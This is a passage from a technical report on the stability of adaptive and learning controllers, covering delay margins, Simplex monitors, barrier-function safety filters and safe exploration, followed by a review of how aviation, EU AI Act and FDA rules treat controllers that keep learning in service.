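Other tests include precautions against learning from poor data. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025), a network on a 38-gram drone learned in wind from the latest ten seconds of flight, with no earlier training. *Neural Barriers* (2026) used a drone of the same weight in wind of 7.6 metres per second, but kept up to 60 seconds of data. Training began only after 500 samples (about 4 seconds of flight) in one version and 2,400 samples (about 20 seconds) in another, and adaptation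 stayed off until the first trained model was ready. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) goes further by validating each newly learned model before the controller uses it.

These flights are good evidence that learning can correct for a new weight or a steady wind within seconds, but weak evidence about slow instability. Drones of this size fly for only minutes on one battery, and parameter drift can take hours or months to cause a failure. A short data buffer might also make drift more likely, because after a minute of calm flight it would contain no data from windy conditions.

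### Old errors or a different problem?

Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, observe that self-tuning regulators and reinforcement learning have essentially the same goal, although their research communities had little contact until recently. They also note that the fragility of certainty equivalence was one reason engineers developed robust adaptive control. On this view, designers of learning controllers risk repeating mistakes that adaptive-control engineers made decades ago.

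Current reinforcement learning gives that view some support. Many popular algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the long-term reward of each action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* points out that the usual update for a neural-network critic can diverge, and that widely used algorithms have no guarantee against this. These algorithms also have an objective that ignores performance during learning. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic".

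The opposing view is that simulation, richer data and added structure change the problem. In the rotor-rig study, the better algorithm settled after about 2,500 simulated episodes of up to a minute each, or roughly 40 hours of operation. A less stable version failed to converge in 15,000 episodes at one setting, but because this happened in simulation, it could not damage any equipment. Classical adaptive controllers were not trained in simulation before they ran on real equipment.

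A structured controller helps by giving the network a smaller task. In *GustPilot* (2026), a learned policy chooses only the drone's velocity, and a conventional controller on board turns that into motor commands. During training, the policy earned more reward when this inner controller resisted wind well than when it was a standard one. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) tunes a structured controller together with a disturbance estimator in randomised simulations. On a real drone in strong wind, the manually tuned baselines converged more slowly than the trained controller and kept a residual position error.

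Each view fits a different design. The second view is largely right for frozen policies, because their weights cannot drift or burst. Their main risks are unmodelled dynamics and situations missing from the training data. Ordinary fixed controllers face those risks too, although their stability margins are easier to calculate.

The first view has more support for controllers that learn in service. The successful experiments rely on small steps, bounded gains and waiting for good data, which resemble the repairs that classical adaptive control needed. A network adds many more parameters for the data to determine, and existing theorems cover it less fully. Schoellig and colleagues still list continual learning in service, with closed-loop guarantees, among the field's open problems.

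## Can a failing adaptive controller be caught and replaced in time?

Where no theorem covers a learning controller, an engineer can add a second system that takes over when the first one fails. It has to act before the failure has gone too far. A signal that starts at y₀ and grows at the rate λ reaches its limit after

t = ln(limit/y₀)/λ.

With λ = 5 per second, the signal grows a hundredfold in 0.92 seconds. Detection, the decision to switch and the actuator's response must all fit into that time. If they take T seconds in total, the signal meanwhile grows by a factor of e^(λT), so the alarm threshold can be no higher than the limit divided by that factor. The last column of the table assumes T = 0.2 seconds.

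| Growth rate (per second) | Time to grow hundredfold | Highest alarm threshold, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 s | 82% |
| 5 | 0.92 s | 37% |
| 50 | 0.09 s | 0.005% |

The first row is close to the three-lag plant with a gain of 150, and the last matches the bursting loop whose estimate had drifted to −0.1. Sensor noise would hide a signal at the 0.005 per cent threshold. The X-15's limit cycle lasted 17 seconds, which is a long time by this measure. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but adaptation can raise the rate as the failure develops.

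### Adaptation reduces the delay a loop can tolerate

Suppose the control input −k·y reaches the plant τ seconds late:

dy/dt = a·y(t) − k·y(t − τ).

At the edge of instability, y oscillates at a constant amplitude with some frequency ω. Substituting such an oscillation gives k·cos(ωτ) = a and k·sin(ωτ) = ω. Squaring and adding these gives ω² = k² − a², so the loop is stable only if k exceeds a and

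τ < arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²).

The right-hand side is the loop's delay margin. With a = 1, raising k from 5 to 16 cuts this margin from about 280 to 94 milliseconds.

The designer of an adaptive loop does not control k directly. In the first section's example with a = 3, raising the adaptation gain from 1 to 100 took the final k from 6.2 to 13.4, which would cut the delay margin from 0.20 to 0.10 seconds. Drift also reduces the margin, but more slowly. In the drift example with a = γ = d = 1, k passes 5 after 21 seconds and 16 after about 19 minutes. A constant delay of 150 milliseconds would be harmless at first but would destabilise the loop after about four minutes.

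Nguyen derives the same formula for optimal control modification under very fast adaptation. For ν = 0.2, which corresponds to k = 5, it gives the 0.28-second limit mentioned earlier, and the simulated loop began to diverge at that delay. For the unmodified adaptive law, the delay margin falls to zero as the adaptation gain grows. Cao and Hovakimyan's *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* describes the same trade-off, in which faster adaptation improves tracking but reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. In *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, the margin of the L1 design stays above a fixed positive value however fast the adaptation, which is what its low-pass filter should achieve.

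### Late results, frozen sensors and saturated actuators

A digital controller adds delay of its own. Suppose it reads the plant every h seconds, applies each result one period later and holds it until the next. For a = 1, the loop is stable if k is greater than 1 and

k·(e^h − 1) < 1.

With a period of 50 milliseconds, k can be as high as 19.5. If an overloaded computer slows to a period of 100 milliseconds, the limit drops to 9.5. A loop with k = 5 would remain stable, but with k = 16 the signals would grow a hundredfold in about 1.8 seconds.

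Neural networks make such delays harder to predict, because the software that runs them is designed for average speed. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced a pendulum with a small network that had to deliver a result every 4 milliseconds. Across 10,000 samples, the full round trip took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest result arrived about 0.02 milliseconds before its deadline.

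A sensor that freezes at a non-zero reading breaks the feedback loop, and the adaptation law dk/dt = γ·y² then keeps raising the gain k in response to the false reading. A fallback controller that uses the same sensor won't help.

Input saturation can make an unstable plant impossible to recover. Take the plant dy/dt = a·y + u, with a > 0 and an input u that can't exceed U in size. If y rises above U/a, it keeps growing even with full opposite input, so a fallback controller has to take over before y reaches U/a.

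### A monitor with a fallback controller

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. A delivery robot's fallback controller, for example, may only need to stop the robot safely.

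1. Before operation, engineers calculate the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can bring the plant back without breaking a safety limit.
2. At each step, the monitor predicts where the main controller's proposed input would take the plant.
3. If the predicted state is inside the recoverable region, the input goes to the plant. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
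4. The main controller resumes only when the state has entered a smaller region well inside the first.

For the plant above with a = U = 1, the recoverable region is |y| < 1. But the main controller might push the wrong way at full strength for T seconds before the fallback controller takes effect. To stay recoverable, y must then start below

2·e^(−T) − 1.

The threshold is 0.64 for T = 0.2 seconds and 0.21 for T = 0.5 seconds. If T exceeds 0.69 seconds, no starting point is safe.

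The monitor therefore relies on a model of the plant under the fallback controller, including the actuator's strength. If a fault cuts that strength by 40 per cent, the recoverable region shrinks to |y| < 0.6, but a monitor with the old threshold would still allow y to reach 0.64. This is especially awkward for adaptive control, because engineers choose it for plants that may change.

The monitor on the pendulum computed an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. It switched to the fallback controller at 1 and back to the network at 0.1, and also checked that the network's output was fresh. When a push led the network towards instability, the fallback controller restored the balance. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step to save computing time, but acknowledged that one bad input could carry the pendulum out of the true recoverable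 region. They relied on their estimate of that region being cautious. In simulations that varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent, they found no unrecoverable state on the estimated boundary. That test does not cover an actuator lag missing from the model or a serious fault.

### How far ahead the monitor has to look

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how unmodelled dynamics affect a monitor. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They injected faults into the main controller, for instance by reversing its steering, and varied how many 50-millisecond steps the monitor looked ahead. The table gives the largest deviation in metres, with results for circular paths in the last two columns.

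| Lookahead | Simulation that matches the model | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 steps | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 steps | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A monitor that looked one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 simulated runs, where the model was exact. On the real robot, the same monitor switched too late, and the robot strayed more than 11 metres. Looking further ahead solved the problem in this case, but Jäger and colleagues found how far ahead it had to look by testing, so the original proof no longer guarantees the result. They hope to include wheel slip and actuator delay in the proof.

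They then used the monitor to protect a neural network that had learned to drive from a human operator. With a lookahead of 12 steps, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs on an urban test track. The fallback controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the protection would fail.

Their tests also did not cover slow instability. The injected faults moved the robot off its path at once, whereas parameter drift can use up a loop's stability margin while the output barely moves. A monitor that checks only the plant's state would not detect this drift until the oscillation began. Checking the adaptive gain as well would give an earlier warning, if the designer knows roughly which gains are safe.

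### False alarms and the return of control

A longer lookahead makes the monitor switch earlier, sometimes when the main controller would have recovered by itself. Noise can also cause false alarms. The robot's recoverable region depended on how sharply the path curved, which the monitor estimated from nearby points on the path. Using a short stretch of path made the estimates noisy and caused false alarms, while using a long one could hide a sharp bend. Even with the long stretch, a sudden change of route caused one false alarm, which lasted a single step.

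A missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one, but a false alarm replaces the better-performing controller unnecessarily. If that controller is adaptive, it also loses data it could have learned from. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, reduces unnecessary takeovers by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one.

Switching itself causes transients. If y is 0.5, an adaptive gain of 16 gives an input of −8 and a fallback gain of 2 gives −1. The jump can excite fast dynamics that neither controller's model includes. On the robot, switching between two fallback controllers during a recovery caused all three violations at a lookahead of 10 steps. One controller had the larger recoverable region and the other was faster, and the violations occurred when the faster one took over directly. A minimum time between switches is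 needed here too, as it is when switching among adaptive candidates.

If an adaptive controller's gain is still 16 when it regains control, the instability will start again. If the adaptive law kept running during the takeover, the gain may be even higher, because the law was responding to errors that another controller produced. The designer has to freeze the parameters during the takeover and reset them to safe values before returning control.

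### Barrier functions correct the input instead of replacing the controller

A control barrier function h(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. A safety filter based on it lets an input through if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive number. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest input that satisfies the inequality. Under this rule h can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the version for digital controllers, in which h must keep at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step.

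To keep y below 1 in the plant dy/dt = a·y + u, let h = 1 − y. The inequality becomes

u ≤ α − (α + a)·y.

While the filter is correcting the input, it acts as a feedback controller with gain α + a. With a = 1 and α = 15, its gain is 16 and its delay margin is 94 milliseconds, so a delay that destabilises a high-gain adaptive controller can destabilise the filter too. Lowering α to 4 raises the delay margin to 280 milliseconds but makes the filter more sensitive to model errors. If the true a is 1.5, y can settle beyond the limit in both cases, at 1.14 with α = 4 and at 1.03 with α = 15.

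*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) shows that when a safety filter in a flight control system is active, it moves the poles of the control loop and removes the guarantees on the loop's robustness margins. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites work on safety filters that create unwanted resting points, limit cycles and unbounded motion.

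Delay can also carry the plant across the boundary without oscillation. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that a filter can't change commands already on their way to the plant. If y is 0.9, the delay is 0.1 seconds and an input of 1 is already on its way, y will reach 1.10 before any correction takes effect. The remedy is to apply the barrier condition to the state predicted for when the command arrives. When disturbances make that prediction too inaccurate, the paper guarantees only that the state will stay within a larger set than the intended safe one.

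Smoothing the measurements doesn't solve the problem either, because it delays them. If y rises by 0.5 per second and a filter delays the reading by 0.2 seconds, the reading is 0.1 too low. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) describes how such a lag lets the physical state cross the boundary while the filtered value still appears safe.

Actuator limits cause a different failure, because there may be no permitted input that satisfies the inequality. With a = 1 and inputs limited to 1, the filter can only just hold y at the boundary, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 would push y across.

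### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of inputs that starts as close as possible to the proposed input, satisfies every limit along the way and brings the plant to a region where a fallback controller is known to work. The filter applies only the first input, then repeats the calculation at the next step. If it finds no new sequence in time, it can use the rest of the previous one.

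Planning ahead lets the filter allow for actuator limits before the plant reaches the boundary. But the filter relies on its model throughout the planning period, so errors accumulate. Schoellig and colleagues explain that such calculations must represent model error as a bounded disturbance or a probability distribution. Suppose the plant has a = 1 and the disturbance is at most 0.1. If the prediction includes no feedback, the uncertainty in y is 0.17 after one second and 0.64 after two, which leaves little room inside a limit of 1. The uncertainty grows more slowly if the prediction includes some feedback. But if the designer has left out an actuator lag, the assumed bound on the disturbance may be wrong.

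Jäger and colleagues chose stored recoverable regions partly because calculating all the reachable states during operation can take too long on a small computer. Their check averaged 0.028 milliseconds over 81,749 decisions and took at most 4.13 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond period, a maximum they have not yet explained.

### A buffer that shrinks as the controller learns

Designers usually allow for unknown parameters by keeping the plant far enough from the boundary for the worst case, which wastes performance once the controller has adapted. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) make the distance depend on the measured error between the plant and its reference model. Their filter changes the command to the reference model to keep the model further from the boundary than the plant is from the model.

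For a limit of y = 1 in the scalar plant, let h = 1 − ym, where ym is the reference model's output. Choose α = 2, a model pole at −2 and a parameter estimate that may be wrong by up to 1. The buffer is then |y·e|/h, and apart from a small constant, the filter requires

dym/dt ≤ 2h − |y·e|/h.

Suppose ym is 0.8. With no error, the model may approach the boundary at up to 0.4 per second. If the plant is 0.05 ahead of the model, the permitted speed falls to 0.19. If it is 0.1 ahead, the model has to move away from the boundary.

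Fisher and colleagues prove that, even without persistent excitation, the plant never crosses the boundary and the buffer vanishes as the tracking error goes to zero. A second version, the error-based safety filter, handles cases where the input strength is unknown. It uses worst-case parameters near the boundary and the reference model further away, and changes gradually from one to the other over a width that depends on the error.

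The proofs assume that the controller measures the full state, that the input can cancel the uncertainty, and that the unknown parameters are constant and lie in known bounded sets. The plant must also start far enough inside the safe region. Limits on the input's size or speed are left for future work. The Rohrs plant would not meet these conditions because its actuator lag is unmeasured.

The tests simulated a 1.1-kilogram mass on a spring and damper, with a controller running at 100 hertz. The desired path ended inside a circular pillar. Both new methods kept the mass out of the pillar and closer to its path than two earlier adaptive barrier methods. The second new method made the command jitter because the controller held each input for a hundredth of a second. Shortening this interval reduced the jitter, as did using data to narrow the parameter ranges. On a real machine, jitter could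 excite the fast dynamics that the proof leaves out.

### Evidence has to come before commitment

A Simplex monitor allows only actions from which the fallback controller can still recover. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows that a rule like this can permanently prevent a controller from learning what it needs. The controller has a list or range of plausible models and must be safe, with high probability, under each of them. Commitment is the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if one of the other plausible models were true. The measurement from that action can't be used to justify taking it, because it arrives only afterwards.

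One example is a device that can heat up when worn. A command u between 0 and 1 earns a reward of u. If the device is worn, the command also uses u² of a heat budget of 2, but a healthy device does not heat up. The sensor reads u plus noise if the device is worn, and only noise if it is healthy. With noise of variance 1, each command provides u²/2 of evidence, measured as the average logarithm of the odds in favour of the true model. A controller that stays within the worn device's budget can therefore collect at most 1 unit of evidence, however it spreads its commands.

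Over 1,000 rounds, with an allowed failure probability of one in a million, the controller needs about 13.8 units to commit, which is more than it can ever collect safely. It can earn at most 45 while staying within the budget, whereas a controller would earn 1,000 if the device were known to be healthy. Saligrama proves that over long runs any controller meeting the safety requirement must give up at least about 18 per cent of this gap, and the loss grows in proportion to time.

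The result depends on the plant and its sensors. If the device recovered 0.1 of its budget each round, a cautious controller could collect enough evidence in about 260 rounds. A sensor that measured the remaining budget directly would also remove the obstacle, because one small safe test would leave a difference the controller could measure repeatedly.

A controller can sometimes learn what it needs from safe operation alone. Suppose a vehicle repeatedly drives towards a wall and brakes fully, and each stop gives a noisy measurement of its unknown braking strength. If the controller sets its speed from a cautious lower estimate of that strength, it stays safe with high probability and its average loss tends to zero. If it uses the plain average, as certainty equivalence would suggest, it hits the wall on the next run with probability one half, however many measurements it has, because the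 average is too high half the time. More data only make the overshoot smaller.

Partial learning can still help. In another simulation, one of eight components had a growing fault, and the controller could inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before it had to act. It could seldom identify the faulty component with enough certainty, but it narrowed the possibilities to an average of 3.6 components and divided its countermeasures among them. This recovered 27.6 per cent of the gap between treating all eight as faulty and knowing which one was faulty. The controller never ruled out the faulty component in 100,000 runs, though the true plant was always one of the eight models it considered.

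## What do safety rules allow a controller to learn in service?

A manufacturer has to convince a regulator before a learning controller can enter service, even if the controller has a monitor and a fallback. The rules differ widely between industries. As of late 2026, the main US and European guidance for aircraft supports only machine-learning systems that have stopped learning before approval. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence permits learning in service under certain conditions, and US medical rules let manufacturers get changes approved in advance.

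### Why approval assumes a fixed design

Engineers certify a controller by analysing and testing one version of it, and their evidence applies only to that version. The earlier drift example with two neglected lags shows how quickly adaptation can make such evidence out of date. When the gain k passes 5, about 21 seconds into the run, the loop has a gain margin of 3.2. Sixteen minutes later, k is 15.4 and the margin has fallen to 1.05.

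Testing every version is not practical either. The controller on the vibrating beam could revise its 30 coefficients every five milliseconds, so an hour of continuous learning would produce 720,000 versions. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concludes that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the evidence has to cover the learning itself. It adds that aviation rules rely on designers to take responsibility for their designs. If a controller keeps learning, its designer may never have seen the version in use during an accident.

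An adaptive-control engineer could reply that the design does not change. In the scalar loop, the adaptive law is fixed and k is an internal quantity, like the accumulated error in an ordinary integrator. The Lyapunov proof is evidence about the learning itself, but only for a plant that matches its model. A regulator who approves an adaptive law must therefore also accept assumptions about unmodelled dynamics and disturbances. Fixed controllers depend on such assumptions too, but their stability margins show how much modelling error they can tolerate.

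### Aviation guidance stops at frozen models

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A manufacturer of learned AI may collect data in service and retrain the system, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but suggests that learning AI may need new ones, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. It gave learning AI a lower priority and expected the work to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027.

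The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, also covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes reinforcement learning, even if the policy is frozen after training.

EASA's guidance also limits how critical the system may be. Aviation standards grade equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below. A controller that moves an airliner's main control surfaces would normally be at level A, so the guidance would not support using a learned model there, even with frozen weights.

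EASA published a proposed third issue in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not list learning in operation among the additions. A system trained by reinforcement learning need not keep learning in operation, because engineers can freeze its policy before flight.

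Concept papers are not binding. EASA's formal rulemaking produced its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, with a three-month consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). According to a blog post, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, the proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The post also mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, to adapt the framework to particular fields such as airworthiness. EASA's (2026) paper for a September 2026 conference still describes NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and does not list a second.

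Industry is writing a joint standard through SAE International in the United States, which numbers it ARP6983, and EUROCAE in Europe, which numbers it ED-324. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first issue that covers only non-adaptive, supervised learning up to level C. The committee chose this scope partly to limit risk "by preventing online learning". The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

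There is no general ban on learning controllers. A company can propose one and agree project-specific conditions with the FAA, but it would have to work out for itself much of how to prove the controller is safe. The FAA encourages companies to gain experience first with lower-risk applications, such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

Whether a controller is frozen or learning also does not determine whether it is stable. The drone controller with a recurrent network would presumably count as frozen because its weights do not change, but its memory can still destabilise the loop. A classical adaptive law with one bounded gain changes a parameter in service, yet engineers can analyse it much more completely than the drone controller.

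### What the EU AI Act means by a feedback loop

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, permits high-risk systems to keep learning in service. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust throughout their life. If a system keeps learning, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

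Control engineers use the term more broadly, since a controller's output is meant to affect the next measurement. Article 15 addresses systems that learn from data distorted by their own errors. Suppose a heating controller underestimates how much heat a building needs. It supplies too little, records low consumption and treats that record as confirmation of its estimate.

Parameter drift fits this description less well, because it can continue while the output stays close to its target. The article's general requirement for resilience to errors and faults is more relevant to drift. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to meet this requirement, and a fallback controller would be one such plan. However, the article sets no stability margin or limit on the speed of adaptation.

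Recital 155 of the Act (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes monitoring in service as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn after approval. Under Article 43, changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

When Article 15 applies depends on the type of system and on later amendments. The 2024 text gave 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists individually, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI safety components in products that already need an outside assessment, the date was 2 August 2027, according to a law firm's copy of the text, Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would postpone these dates to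 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under the original dates, systems for the individually listed uses would already have to comply, so a manufacturer has to check the amended Act.

Article 15 applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. That proposal excludes systems that keep learning, although the Act sets requirements for them.

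### Changes approved in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers manufacturers a middle course between freezing a device and letting it learn freely. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a manufacturer should submit:

- a description of the planned changes,
- the method for developing, validating and installing them,
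- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The National Law Review notes that a plan can cover changes the software makes automatically, known as continuous learning, as well as changes that need human action. But the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must implement the changes exactly as planned.

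For a pump that adjusts a drug to control a patient's blood pressure, a plan might let the software change the controller's gain by up to 20 per cent from its approved value, at most once an hour, and only after the new gain passes a test on recorded data. If the plan just allowed the pump to improve itself, nobody could say in advance which changes to test. The plan is only one part of the evidence. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* gives separate, non-binding advice on devices that use feedback from a patient to control treatment.

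Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate. The U.S. Code also allows only the version approved before any changes under a plan to serve as the predicate. This prevents a series of small changes from taking devices far from the original evidence, even if each device looks similar to the one before.

### Comparing the ways to limit learning

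Besides freezing the controller, a manufacturer can update it with approval, let it adapt within fixed limits, or let it learn while a monitor supervises it. Each option needs different evidence.

| Option | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the controller | Tests of one version under all expected conditions | Cannot adjust to unexpected conditions |
| Install approved updates | Tests of each new version | Out of date between updates |
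| Adapt within limits | Tests across the permitted range, and a limit on the speed of change | The range may exclude what a damaged plant needs |
| Learn behind a monitor | Proof that the monitor and fallback controller work | The plant may no longer match the monitor's model |

Approved updates work well for gradual wear. An actuator that loses 2 per cent of its strength each month loses about a fifth in a year, and a fixed controller with ordinary stability margins can usually tolerate that loss until the next update. Approved updates cannot help when an aircraft loses part of its tail and may have only seconds to recover.

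A controller that adapts within approved limits can respond in time, but the approval has to restrict how fast the gain changes as well as how far. Rapid changes among gains that are each stable when held fixed can make the system unstable.

When a monitor can switch from an adaptive controller to a fallback, most of what designers have to prove is about the fallback. The FAA asks why designers don't use a backup system as the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. A delivery robot's backup may only be able to stop the robot, so it can't do the primary controller's job. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so if it is damaged, its fallback controller has to keep flying it. That may be the task that led the designer to choose adaptation.

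### The case against freezing

The plant can still change after the controller is frozen. The FAA acknowledges that learned AI may perform worse when conditions fall outside the range its designers considered. Its approach is to monitor the system in service and correct it, as with a conventional system. This works better for gradual wear than for sudden damage.

Dydek and colleagues made a stronger argument, claiming that a modern adaptive controller would have kept every X-15 flight safe. The improved stability margins in NASA's NF-15B tests gave their argument some support. EASA also accepts, in its September 2026 paper, that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not.

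The scalar loop shows when a fixed controller is not enough. The plant is dy/dt = y + b·u, with feedback u = −k·y and two lags of 0.1 seconds in the loop. The actuator's effectiveness, b, is 1 without damage. The loop is stable if b·k is between 1 and 16.2. A fixed gain of k = 8 therefore has a gain margin of 2 on the undamaged plant and keeps the loop stable until the actuator has lost 87.5 per cent of its effectiveness.

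If damage leaves only 5 per cent, k must be above 20. A gain that high would destabilise the undamaged plant, so no fixed gain works both before and after the damage. An adaptive controller could find a suitable gain if its limits allow k to exceed 20, but then drift or a false reading could make the undamaged plant unstable. If a regulator permits only gains that are safe for the undamaged plant, an adaptive controller can tolerate no more damage than a fixed gain at the top of the permitted range. It could still help by keeping the gain lower in normal operation, which leaves a larger margin for delay.

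Certification has traditionally given designers little credit for the accidents a system might prevent. According to a personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's proposed third issue would change this. EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. But this would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would not help a flight controller that might save a badly damaged aircraft.

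Opponents of freezing are right that a fixed design is not automatically safer, but they have a harder time showing that a particular adaptive controller would save more aircraft than it loses. Severe damage is rare, but an adaptive law that is always on can fail on any flight. Suppose damage that only adaptation could overcome occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and adaptation always saves the aircraft. The controller then saves more aircraft than it loses only if adaptation itself causes fewer than one loss per 10 million flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from flying alone would take about 30 million hours without such a loss.

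Designers can improve the balance by keeping adaptation inactive until the plant stops behaving as expected, roughly as NASA's controller for large rockets does. Adaptation would then put a healthy aircraft at risk only after a false alarm, so the designer would also have to show how often false alarms occur.
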